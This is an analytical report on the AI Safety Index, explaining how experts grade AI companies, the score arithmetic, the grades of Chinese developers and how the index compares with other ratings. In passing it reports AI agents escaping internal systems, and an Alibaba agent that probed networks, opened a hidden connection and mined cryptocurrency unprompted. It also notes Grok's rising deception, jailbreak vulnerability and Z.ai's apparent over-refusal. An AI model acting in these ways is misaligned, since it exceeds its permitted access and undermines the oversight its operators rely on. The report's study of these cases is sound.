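For the AI Safety Index, staff at the Future of Life Institute collect evidence on each company, and a panel of outside experts uses it to assign letter grades. The index covers much more than written policies, but outsiders can see less of how it is graded than they can with SaferAI, which publishes a reason for each mark it gives.

### Collecting the evidence

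For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute looked for companies with highly capable models that were still investing in new ones. It judged capability partly by the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. That probably helped Mistral, the only European company in the index, get in for the first time.

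The staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests of the company's flagship model for dangerous capabilities, and the part outsiders played in them |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, serious incidents and military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | The text of the company's framework, using SaferAI's criteria |
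| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about models and incidents, voluntary pledges, and positions on regulation |

The names of the domains can be misleading. Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing, while who makes decisions about risk is covered under safety frameworks.

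Most of the evidence is public, including system cards, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. To fill gaps, the institute emailed each company a survey of 35 questions on 20 April. Almost half were about whistleblowing policies. Others covered outside testing, safety teams and the use of models inside the company, and two covered the company's ties, including financial ones, to its outside evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. xAI failed to reply for the first time since the index began. Replying is one of the ten information-sharing indicators, so a company can earn some credit just by taking part.

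The staff put everything into grading sheets, which fill about 85 pages of the report. One sheet compares how companies tested their models for biological and chemical risks. It records that OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as highly capable in this area and lists the tests OpenAI ran. Meta judged that its Muse Spark model was high-risk without safeguards but "moderate or lower" with them. xAI gave test results for Grok 4.1 but did not assign it a risk level. The entry for Mistral Large 3 is "Not Mentioned".

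The grades are based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic's grade for risk assessment is based on Claude Opus 4.7, so a foreign government cannot learn from it how the company tested Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public later that month.

### From evidence to letters

Four of the seven reviewers, Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sharon Li, are machine learning or computer science academics in the United States and Canada. Yi Zeng heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, Robert Trager studies international AI governance at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

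Reviewers grade only the domains they know well, so a grade may rest on fewer than seven opinions. They give each domain a single letter grade and decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. One reviewer might base a risk assessment grade mostly on whether outsiders tested the model before release, while another might give more weight to the company's own tests.

The Future of Life Institute tells reviewers to grade against absolute standards rather than rank companies against each other. A company can therefore come first with a poor grade, and the grades depend heavily on what reviewers consider adequate. In a comment the institute published with the December 2025 edition, Russell set a very high bar, wanting proof that companies could reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. He compared this to the requirements for nuclear reactors. Axios'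 *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that Russell, Krueger and Maharaj are among several panelists with serious concerns about advanced AI. Less worried reviewers might have given higher grades for the same evidence.

To combine the grades, the institute converts letters into numbers on the scale that American universities use. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. A company's score in each domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, so a B, a C+ and a C would give (3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0) ÷ 3 = 2.43, or C+. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

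### The Summer 2026 results

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | **C+ (2.66)** | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | **C (2.28)** | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | **C (2.01)** | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | **D+ (1.32)** | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
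| Z.ai | **D- (0.88)** | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | **D- (0.87)** | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | **F (0.65)** | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | **F (0.47)** | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | **F (0.33)** | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic's biggest lead over OpenAI is in governance. The two companies have matching letter grades in risk assessment and in existential safety, the domains closest to the technical work of finding and controlling dangerous models. Anthropic's first place is therefore weaker evidence of greater safety competence than the overall scores suggest.

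A company can get a D+ for existential safety without an explicit strategy for keeping control of very advanced AI. The reviewers found no such strategy at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but scored them above the other companies because they had published more relevant research and given more support to outside researchers.

Meta came fourth. Reviewers credited it with more testing and a more detailed framework, but marked it down for harm to children, citing a $375 million jury verdict against the company. They gave xAI a failing grade on current harms because of reports that Grok had generated sexual images of children on a large scale. They also found no procedure at xAI linking its danger thresholds to model release decisions, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

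Mistral came last, with an F in every domain except information sharing. It had no safety framework, did not answer the survey and did badly on safety benchmarks, and the reviewers thought its leaders consistently played down the risks of frontier AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models' weights, whose customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. That may be a fair objection to some indicators in the current harms domain, such as the one on whether users can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. But a company that releases weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Meta published its framework while it was a leading advocate of open weights.

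The four highest-ranked companies are all American, but so is xAI, which ranked lower. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, asked Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, about the pattern. Tegmark declined to guess whether the top three did well because they were American or because they were the richest and had been working on safety the longest.

### Why Anthropic's letters don't average 2.66

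A reader who tries to reproduce Anthropic's overall score from its six letters will get a different number:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 15.3 ÷ 6 = 2.55

The Future of Life Institute averages a company's numerical domain scores before converting them to letters, and it rounds down to the nearest letter grade. The July 2025 edition shows the rounding because it printed the numbers for risk assessment next to the letters. OpenAI got a C (2.0) for its 2.2, although 2.2 is closer to a C+ (2.3). A letter grade therefore marks the lowest score a company could have had. Anthropic's reported overall score is 2.66, and its numerical domain scores were on average 0.11 higher than the values of its letter grades.

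All nine companies have a higher overall score than the average of their domain letter grades. The gap is largest at the bottom of the scale, because an F covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7. Mistral's letters average 0.12, but its reported score is 0.33, which is about 2 points in total across the six domains. Information sharing can have supplied no more than 1 of those points, so the reviewers must have given Mistral the rest in domains they marked F.

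Letter grades also hide who is ahead. The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI now leads on risk assessment, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a C+ in that domain. Letter grades can also make a tiny change look significant. OpenAI's overall score fell by 0.03 between the last two editions, from 2.31 to 2.28, which took it below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Anthropic, at 2.66, missed a B- by 0.04. Another quarter of a point in one domain would have given it the index's first overall grade in the B range.

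The report is not always consistent about these letters. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the table and a C+ in the text, and C is correct under the institute's rule. The text also states that no company exceeds a C- for existential safety, which is true but misleading, since the best grade was a D+. Elsewhere it refers to eight companies and then lists nine. These slips don't affect the scores, but an official is safer quoting the number from the table.

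### What the averages hide

Each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has. If reviewers weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four on safety frameworks would count for about 4.2% of the total and each of the ten on information sharing for about 1.7%. The actual weights vary from reviewer to reviewer, and outsiders cannot work them out.

A government worried mainly about catastrophic accidents might want privacy and openness to count for less than risk assessment. If it dropped current harms and information sharing and averaged the grades in the other four domains, Anthropic would have 2.3, OpenAI 2.0, Google DeepMind 1.8, Meta 1.1, xAI 0.4 and Mistral 0. The order of these six companies would be the same, so it doesn't depend on weighting all six domains equally.

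Disagreement among the reviewers is harder to allow for, because the institute publishes some of their comments but keeps their individual grades confidential. A domain score of 2.0 could mean that everyone gave a C, or that half the reviewers gave an A and the other half an F. A unanimous C would be much better evidence. The comments show that reviewers sometimes read the same evidence differently. On governance at Mistral and two of the Chinese companies, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there.

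A change of reviewers can also change a grade. Suppose four reviewers gave a company B, B, C+ and C for a domain. The average would be 2.58, a C+. If the reviewer who gave the C left the panel and the others repeated their grades, the average would rise to 2.77, a B-, although the company had done nothing new. The overall score would rise by only 0.03, but if the same thing happened in all six domains, it would rise by 0.19, almost as much as OpenAI gained between July and December 2025.

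### Four editions

The index has grown by one company with each new edition: DeepSeek in July 2025, Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026. The 2024 letter grades below come from the United Nations University, and that year's indicator count comes from Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
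| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| **Anthropic** | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| **OpenAI** | D+ | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| **Google DeepMind** | D+ | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| **Meta** | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| **xAI** | D- | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |

All five American companies got better grades in the second edition than in the first. They may have improved, but the second report describes only marginal improvements in the leading companies' model cards. Changes in method could explain much of the rise. Between editions, the institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 and shortened its survey. It also lost two reviewers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and added one.

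The third edition has 35 indicators, but comparing that total with the previous edition's would understate how much changed. The institute dropped two tests of how well models resist attacks and added benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It began counting whether companies had signed the Seoul commitments and the European Union's Code of Practice, and whether they had endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. It also moved lobbying from governance to information sharing.

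Anthropic's overall score barely changed, but four of its six domain grades did, two of them in ways that are hard to explain by its conduct. Its governance grade fell from A- to B-, even though the Future of Life Institute said Anthropic had improved in governance by sharing more about its whistleblowing policy. One possible reason is that lobbying, where reviewers viewed Anthropic fairly favourably, no longer counted toward that grade. Its risk assessment grade rose from C+ in July 2025 to B in December, even though the reviewers had praised Anthropic in July as the only company to run a trial of whether its model helped people with dangerous biology, and noted in December that it had not run one in its latest round of testing. The panel had two new members by then, but without individual grades it is impossible to tell whether they affected the results.

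The last two editions are easier to compare because the institute kept all 35 indicators, adding only those on serious incidents and military use, and six of the seven reviewers had served on the previous panel. The scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each changed by less than 0.1. Meta gained 0.22 and moved from sixth place to fourth, while xAI lost 0.52 and fell from fourth to seventh. Only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth in December 2025, so xAI's earlier rank meant little, but its drop of half a point is too large to dismiss for that reason.

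xAI ignored the survey for the edition in which its governance grade fell from D to F and its information-sharing grade from C to D. Its score may have dropped partly because it didn't respond, so the drop doesn't prove that xAI became less careful. DeepSeek, which also publishes little, lost 0.55. The reviewers may have become stricter with companies that give them little to assess.

Even in this closer comparison, a company's grade can rise while it weakens an important promise. Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause unilaterally with one to consider a pause if its competitors do the same. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's grade for its safety framework nevertheless rose from C+ to B-. Reviewers credited the company's detailed thresholds and outside checks on its compliance, but readers can't see how much the weaker pledge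 lowered the grade.

### What the institute cannot check

The institute acknowledges that it has to take companies' claims on trust and that it often cannot tell poor practice from poor transparency, because companies decide what to disclose. It also says that its focus on what it can document may lead it to undervalue a company's safety culture, and that its benchmarks and incident records probably understate the harm AI already does.

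Outside testing only partly makes up for this. The reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI, for example, offered to pay their outside evaluators. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing finished only after its staff had been using the model widely. For a government worried about agents escaping from a developer's internal systems, as happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, tests this late miss a dangerous period.

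The index has an even larger gap on model theft. The institute says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, such as whether a model could help an attacker break into a network. A foreign government can therefore learn almost nothing from Anthropic's C+ for risk assessment about whether a spy could steal Claude.

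## What do the grades of Chinese developers measure?

Chinese developers publish less about safety than the leading American ones, so ratings based on published evidence have little information about them. SaferAI's 2025 study left them out, and AI Lab Watch covered only one, DeepSeek. Only the AI Safety Index has graded several Chinese companies, and it has done so repeatedly. It has included Z.ai since the first edition.

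| | Z.ai, Jul 2025 | Z.ai, Dec 2025 | Z.ai, Jul 2026 | DeepSeek, Jul 2025 | DeepSeek, Dec 2025 | DeepSeek, Jul 2026 | Alibaba, Dec 2025 | Alibaba, Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Risk assessment | F | D+ | F | F | D | F | D | F |
| Current harms | D | D | C- | D | D+ | D- | D+ | C- |
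| Safety frameworks | F | D- | D- | F | F | F | F | D- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance | D+ | D | F | D+ | D | F | D+ | D- |
| Information sharing | D | C- | D | F | C- | D- | D+ | D |

No Chinese company got better than a D overall in these three editions, but the scores changed a lot. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled between July and December 2025 and then fell by more than half.

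### Why DeepSeek rose and fell

There is little evidence that DeepSeek became more careful and then less careful within a year, though it may have. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited the company with helping to write standards and noted that its employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks. That could explain why its information-sharing grade rose from F to C-, but not why its risk assessment grade rose from F to D. The institute was still asking the company to publish system cards and basic model evaluations, and DeepSeek hadn't answered the survey.

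A change in the tests may have helped raise DeepSeek's grade for current harms from D to D+ in the December 2025 edition. In July, the institute had urged DeepSeek to fix an extreme vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Before the December edition, it dropped two attack tests, one of which measured automated jailbreaking. DeepSeek's models still seem vulnerable. The institute's 2026 evidence includes a test in which attackers try to make AI agents misbehave. DeepSeek's V4 model scored 90.9 on a scale where lower is better, about as badly as the xAI and Mistral models, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's models scored below 45.

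The panel had also changed. Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined for the December edition. Zeng was the first reviewer based in China since DeepSeek entered the index. The two newcomers are unlikely to have caused the whole rise. If the six existing reviewers had repeated their July grades, the newcomers would have had to give DeepSeek an average of 2.97, almost a B:

(6 × 0.37 + 2 × 2.97) ÷ 8 = 1.02

Even Anthropic scored only 2.67 in that edition. The calculation wrongly assumes that every reviewer graded every domain, but it suggests that the existing reviewers also became more generous.

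The method barely changed for the July 2026 edition, but DeepSeek's score lost most of its earlier gain. The institute was now grading V4 and found no published tests of it for dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek may have published less about V4 than about its earlier model. The institute's summary doesn't name any safety practice that DeepSeek had given up. The score ended only 0.10 above where it started, so the December grade looks like the exception.

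### What Z.ai told the institute

Z.ai is the only Chinese company that answered the latest survey, and its answers explain some of the changes in its grades. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute praised it for letting outside evaluators publish their findings without censorship. In the 2026 survey, Z.ai gave evidence about its own conduct when it answered that it had not commissioned any independent tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing its model. Its risk assessment grade fell from D+ to F.

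The fall in Z.ai's governance grade from D to F is harder to explain. The company reported no changes since the previous year to its whistleblowing arrangements, the main subject of that domain. The reviewers may have judged the same facts more strictly.

Some of Z.ai's other answers were more favourable. It reported that within the past year it had:

- tested its ability to return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours
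- tested its ability to restrict a model's capabilities quickly
- held a live emergency drill.

It also reported having an emergency plan with a named commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and contacts at government agencies. Its safety team has at least ten technical staff, though they work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks.

Z.ai also told the institute that it had a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests showed that a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI answered that it had no such policy. But Z.ai hasn't published the safety framework it promised at Seoul, so outsiders don't know what risk it would consider unacceptable. It also hasn't published its plan for controlling very advanced AI, explaining that the field was developing rapidly and the solutions were still uncertain.

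The survey asked whether companies had deliberately trained a model to be good at dangerous tasks, to find out how dangerous it could become. Z.ai said it had done this for deception and autonomy. OpenAI said it had not done so for GPT-5.5, because it had tested versions of the model that did not refuse requests and was not releasing the weights. The test matters more for Z.ai because it releases its weights, and anyone who downloads them can do the same training. The institute counts such training as a form of elicitation, yet its grading sheet on elicitation has "Not Mentioned" for Z.ai.

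The reviewers received the survey answers as well as the grading sheets, so they may still have considered this one. But Z.ai gave no results, and nobody outside the company has checked its answers.

The institute also appears to have printed Z.ai's answers about emergencies in Alibaba's row of the grading sheet on safety incidents, although Alibaba did not return the survey. The reviewers credited Z.ai for its emergency preparations, but some may have credited Alibaba for them too.

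### How the institute treats Chinese regulation

When the Future of Life Institute gave both Chinese companies failing grades in July 2025, it cautioned that it was scoring companies on self-governance and information sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It also noted that China already regulated advanced AI, so companies there relied less on governing themselves. The United States and Britain had no comparable rules for frontier AI at the time.

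By December the institute was giving reviewers a briefing on Chinese regulation. The reviewers praised several practices that Chinese law required. The institute concluded that rules on labelling and incident reporting, along with voluntary technical standards, gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western companies on some indicators.

The 2026 briefing sorts the rules by how much force they have, and national laws and regulations have the most. They require companies to register their algorithms, assess security before launching a service, label AI-generated content and keep records of where training data came from. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of a service and, in some cases, prison.

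Technical standards are voluntary, but ignoring them can be risky. For example, a 2025 standard describes how to carry out the security assessment that the law requires, and regulators refer to it when they judge whether a company has complied. Draft rules and policy speeches have no legal force, but companies often follow them early to stay on good terms with the government.

Watermarking is an example of how these rules can affect the evidence. Chinese companies must put visible labels on AI-generated content that might mislead people and add hidden data identifying the provider to each file. In its grading sheet, the institute therefore gives DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba a single "Yes", citing the national standard and the government's efforts to enforce it. For Anthropic, the institute found no watermarking of text. The Chinese companies' entry describes their legal obligations rather than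 the results of checks on their products.

A legal duty doesn't guarantee compliance. Chinese law bars AI companies from collecting unnecessary personal information, but China's National Cyber Security Information Centre publicly named Z.ai's chatbot for collecting more than users had authorized. The case shows that Chinese authorities check compliance with some of these duties and sometimes criticize a leading developer in public.

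The rules also largely omit the risks that matter most to a foreign government. According to the briefing, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addresses frontier risks or explains how to assess them. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons among the dangerous capabilities of large models, but the evaluation it requires covers only help with cyberattacks. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a national policy document, recommends regular tests for loss of control but isn't binding. Shenzhen requires assessments of high-risk AI, but its rules don't apply to these companies' models, which come from Beijing and Zhejiang.

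This weakens the July 2025 caveat. Regulation can replace a company's own policy on labelling or privacy, but China has no binding rules equivalent to a safety framework that covers biological weapons or loss of control.

In July 2026 the institute was much harsher, writing that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. It called deferring entirely to government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for existential safety. Seven months earlier it had praised Z.ai's willingness to defer to outside authorities in an emergency.

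The two judgements are partly compatible. A company can follow its regulator's instructions in an emergency and still need its own plan for controlling an AI that is more capable than its engineers. The charge of passivity also can't have lowered the companies' grades for existential safety, which were already F. But the institute gave all three companies identical recommendations, which suggests that it was partly judging a national system. If a D- mostly reflects Chinese law, a foreign government would learn more from the law itself than from the grade.

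### The Chinese industry's own commitments

Chinese companies have also made their own promises. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed in December 2024. A think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced the commitments, which Z.ai and Alibaba have also signed.

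Singer found the Chinese commitments so similar to the Seoul commitments, with identical wording in places, that he thought the Seoul text had probably inspired them. Both include promises by developers to attack their own models to look for severe threats, be open about what the models can and can't do, and set up teams or bodies responsible for security. The Chinese commitments go further on protecting data and infrastructure, and have a specific line on open-source models.

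The main difference is that red lines, meaning risks that a company will not accept, are central to the Seoul commitments but get much less emphasis in the Chinese text. Singer suggests that red lines might have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI. A promise without a threshold is hard for an outsider to check, because no particular test result would show that the company had broken it.

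The commitments may matter more in China than a voluntary pledge would elsewhere. Singer points out that the industry alliance behind them issued a pledge and recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A foreign government could therefore treat the commitments as an early sign of what Beijing might require.

The pledges did little for the companies' grades. One reviewer for the 2026 index dismissed such pledges as generic. All three companies had signed the same document, but DeepSeek got an F for safety frameworks while Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, partly because they had dedicated safety teams. In January 2025, Singer had hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments and publish frameworks alongside their Western counterparts. By the summer of 2026, none of these three had published a framework.

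### Grading silence

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all got an F for risk assessment in July 2026, and the grading sheets contain very little about any of them. For DeepSeek and Alibaba, the Future of Life Institute entered "Not Mentioned" under biological and chemical risks, hacking, AI research, scheming and manipulation.

The institute's grading scale defines an F in this domain as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." Reviewers can see that DeepSeek has published no assessment of V4, but they can't tell from this whether harm is uncontrolled. The company may have run no tests, or it may have kept the results to itself. It may also have given some to Chinese regulators, who require a security assessment before launch. That assessment probably includes little about biological weapons, since no binding Chinese rule requires it to cover them.

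When a developer publishes no results from tests for dangerous capabilities, that can still be evidence that the results were bad, but only if the developer had a reason to publish good ones. American developers face customers, lawmakers and researchers who ask to see these tests. DeepSeek answers mainly to the Chinese government, which doesn't require it to publish them. Its silence is therefore weaker evidence of a bad result than OpenAI's would be.

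Nationality doesn't explain these grades by itself. Mistral had the same "Not Mentioned" entries and also got an F. xAI, which published some tests, got a D-. Those tests showed that Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor. Publishing bad results led to a slightly better grade than publishing nothing, which gives companies a reason to disclose them.

How a company presents a test also matters. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which measures whether AI can find vulnerabilities in real software. Anthropic used the same benchmark to assess the risk that Claude could help hackers, while Z.ai presented its score as an achievement. The institute noted that Z.ai's result had nothing to do with risk assessment. A foreign official could still use the score as evidence of how dangerous GLM-5 might be, even though it doesn't show that Z.ai treated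 hacking as a risk.

Silence can lower a company's governance grade more than a bad record can. Alibaba got a D- even though reviewers cited its documented retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault, while Z.ai got an F although nobody had reported retaliation there.

The sheets on safety incidents contain stronger evidence about competence because they describe actual events. In 2025 researchers at Wiz, a security company, found a DeepSeek database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million records, including users' chats and keys for accessing DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek secured it within about half an hour of Wiz's warning but never replied. A company that leaves a database like this open may well be careless with other things, including model weights. The incident is more useful to a government worried about theft than DeepSeek's F for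 risk assessment, though it is only one case.

Alibaba's record is more mixed. During a training run, an experimental agent called ROME began probing internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used Alibaba's processors to mine cryptocurrency, all without being told to. The company's firewall detected this before its researchers did, which shows a weakness in supervision but also a security layer that worked. Alibaba then described the episode in a research paper, and the reviewers credited it for being open and handling the problem properly.

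### How the models behave

Of all the domain grades, the one for current harms depends least on what a company chooses to publish, because outsiders can test the models. In 2026 Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- in this domain, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta and xAI. It supplied about a third of Z.ai's and Alibaba's total scores, but less than a fifth of Anthropic's.

The institute used four sets of benchmarks. The table shows three of them, plus one test from the Center for AI Safety set:

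| | HELM Safety (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | Center for AI Safety average (lower is better) | Dangerous virology questions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 | 42.3 |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 | 84.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 57.7 | 99.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56.3 | 99.5 |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 54.5 | 98.4 |
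| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 60.2 | 100.0 |

Stanford's HELM Safety combines five tests on subjects such as jailbreaks and discrimination. Alibaba scored highest of the eight companies with results. Z.ai came first on Stanford's AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies.

Z.ai's model may have part of that lead because it refuses too much. It scored 0.46 on XSTest, the part of HELM Safety that checks the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and no other company scored below 0.75. Alibaba's Center for AI Safety average is also slightly too high, or at least isn't comparable with the others, because Alibaba had no result for the attacks on agents.

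For a government worried about biological weapons, the last column matters more than the averages. The institute says this test measures how often models refuse hazardous expert-level questions about viruses. Since lower scores are better, the numbers appear to be the percentage of questions a model did not refuse. If so, the three Chinese models refused almost none of the questions, but the same is true of Google's.

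The domain also covers military use, where the evidence on Chinese companies is mostly allegations by the US government. In January 2025 it put Z.ai on a trade blacklist, saying the company had advanced China's military modernization. US officials have also accused Alibaba and DeepSeek of helping the Chinese military. Z.ai and Alibaba deny the allegations, and DeepSeek has not responded. The reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, so these accusations probably had little effect on the Chinese companies' grades.

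A government also learns less from a model's good behaviour in a test when the weights are public. DeepSeek and Z.ai release the weights of their strongest models without safeguards that resist tampering, while Alibaba keeps its strongest model closed. Z.ai's C- therefore applies to GLM as the company released it, and a user could remove the model's refusals by retraining it. However, public weights also allow a foreign government's own experts to download the model and run the tests for dangerous capabilities that Z.ai and DeepSeek have not published.

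## Why do the ratings disagree, and who disputes them?

In July 2025 all three ratings had recent scores for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. SaferAI released its scores on 17 July, the same day the Future of Life Institute released its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025). A surviving copy of AI Lab Watch shows the scores Stein-Perlman had given the companies by 13 July.

| | SaferAI | AI Safety Index | AI Lab Watch |
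|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st (35%) | 1st (2.64) | 1st (27%) |
| OpenAI | 2nd (33%) | 2nd (2.10) | 3rd (17%) |
| Google DeepMind | 4th (20%) | 3rd (1.76) | 2nd (21%) |
| Meta | 3rd (22%) | 5th (1.06) | 4th (5%) |
| xAI | 5th (18%) | 4th (1.23) | 5th (3%) |

Anthropic came first in all three ratings, and OpenAI always ranked above Meta and xAI. The other places varied. SaferAI put Meta third and xAI last, while the AI Safety Index put Google DeepMind third and Meta last.

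### How closely do the rankings match?

A common way to compare two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The calculation starts with the difference between each company's two ranks. Between SaferAI and the AI Safety Index, the difference is 0 for Anthropic and OpenAI, 1 for Google DeepMind and xAI, and 2 for Meta. The squares of these differences add up to 6, so for five companies the correlation is:

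1 − (6 × 6) ÷ (5 × (5² − 1)) = 1 − 36 ÷ 120 = 0.7

Five companies are too few to show much, though the agreement looks fairly strong. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 match SaferAI's at least this well, so a random ranking would reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

The correlation also depends on very small gaps between scores. If Meta had scored 0.18 points higher in the AI Safety Index, it would have overtaken xAI, and the correlation would have been 0.9. If Google DeepMind had also scored three percentage points higher with SaferAI, the two rankings would have been identical.

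AI Lab Watch's ranking correlates at 0.8 with the AI Safety Index's and at 0.7 with SaferAI's. An official could reasonably conclude that the raters agreed about which company was first, but not that they had established the order of the rest.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

The clearest disagreement is about the distance between Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI had Meta slightly ahead. (AI Lab Watch's July table has 21% for Google DeepMind.)

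SaferAI counts only explicit commitments in safety frameworks, while the other two ratings also count things like research and model cards. Meta's framework had more detail than Google DeepMind's on how its models might cause harm and how the company would monitor them after release. Google DeepMind's relied more on loose phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

The other ratings' numbers support this explanation. Google DeepMind's lead over Meta in AI Lab Watch was about 16 points, and 11.5 of them came from the categories for risk assessment and safety research, which reward tests and publications that SaferAI doesn't count. The Future of Life Institute also printed numerical scores for each domain in that edition:

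| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Current harms | 2.5 | 1.65 | 1.5 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Existential safety | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Governance | 1.0 | 0.85 | 1.85 |
| Information sharing | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| **Overall** | **1.76** | **1.06** | **1.23** |

Nearly half of Google DeepMind's lead over Meta came from information sharing, and none of it came from safety frameworks. The reviewers, who had SaferAI's analysis when they graded the frameworks, gave all three companies the same score. SaferAI's own scores for the three differed by at most four points, so the raters hardly disagreed about the documents they had both assessed.

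The raters disagreed about which parts of a framework matter most. The institute published SaferAI's marks in separate score sheets, including *Risk Identification* (2025), *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) and *Risk Governance* (2025). Meta had the best score of the five companies on the first two, with 33% and 36%, but the worst on governance, with 15%. SaferAI weights these dimensions equally, but one of the institute's reviewers gave more weight to governance and risk treatment, reasoning that understanding a risk matters little if nobody has the power to act on it. A reviewer with this view would have had less reason to put Meta ahead.

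### Two comparisons from 2026

The two rankings have since moved closer together. SaferAI's revised scores kept the five companies in the same order, but Meta overtook xAI in the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. The correlation between the two rankings is now 0.9.

The ratings partly cover different documents. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, before the institute's reviewers gave their grades. Anthropic had also published a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, but SaferAI kept to the older document because it was more comprehensive.

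eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a further assessment, from April 2026, in which the University of California, Berkeley, compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with high-priority practices for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. It found that the companies followed these practices to varying degrees, and called for stronger documentation and controls in areas including risk assessment and the management of models after release. eWEEK gives no scores or ranking, so its article doesn't show whether Google or Meta does better.

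### Are these really separate opinions?

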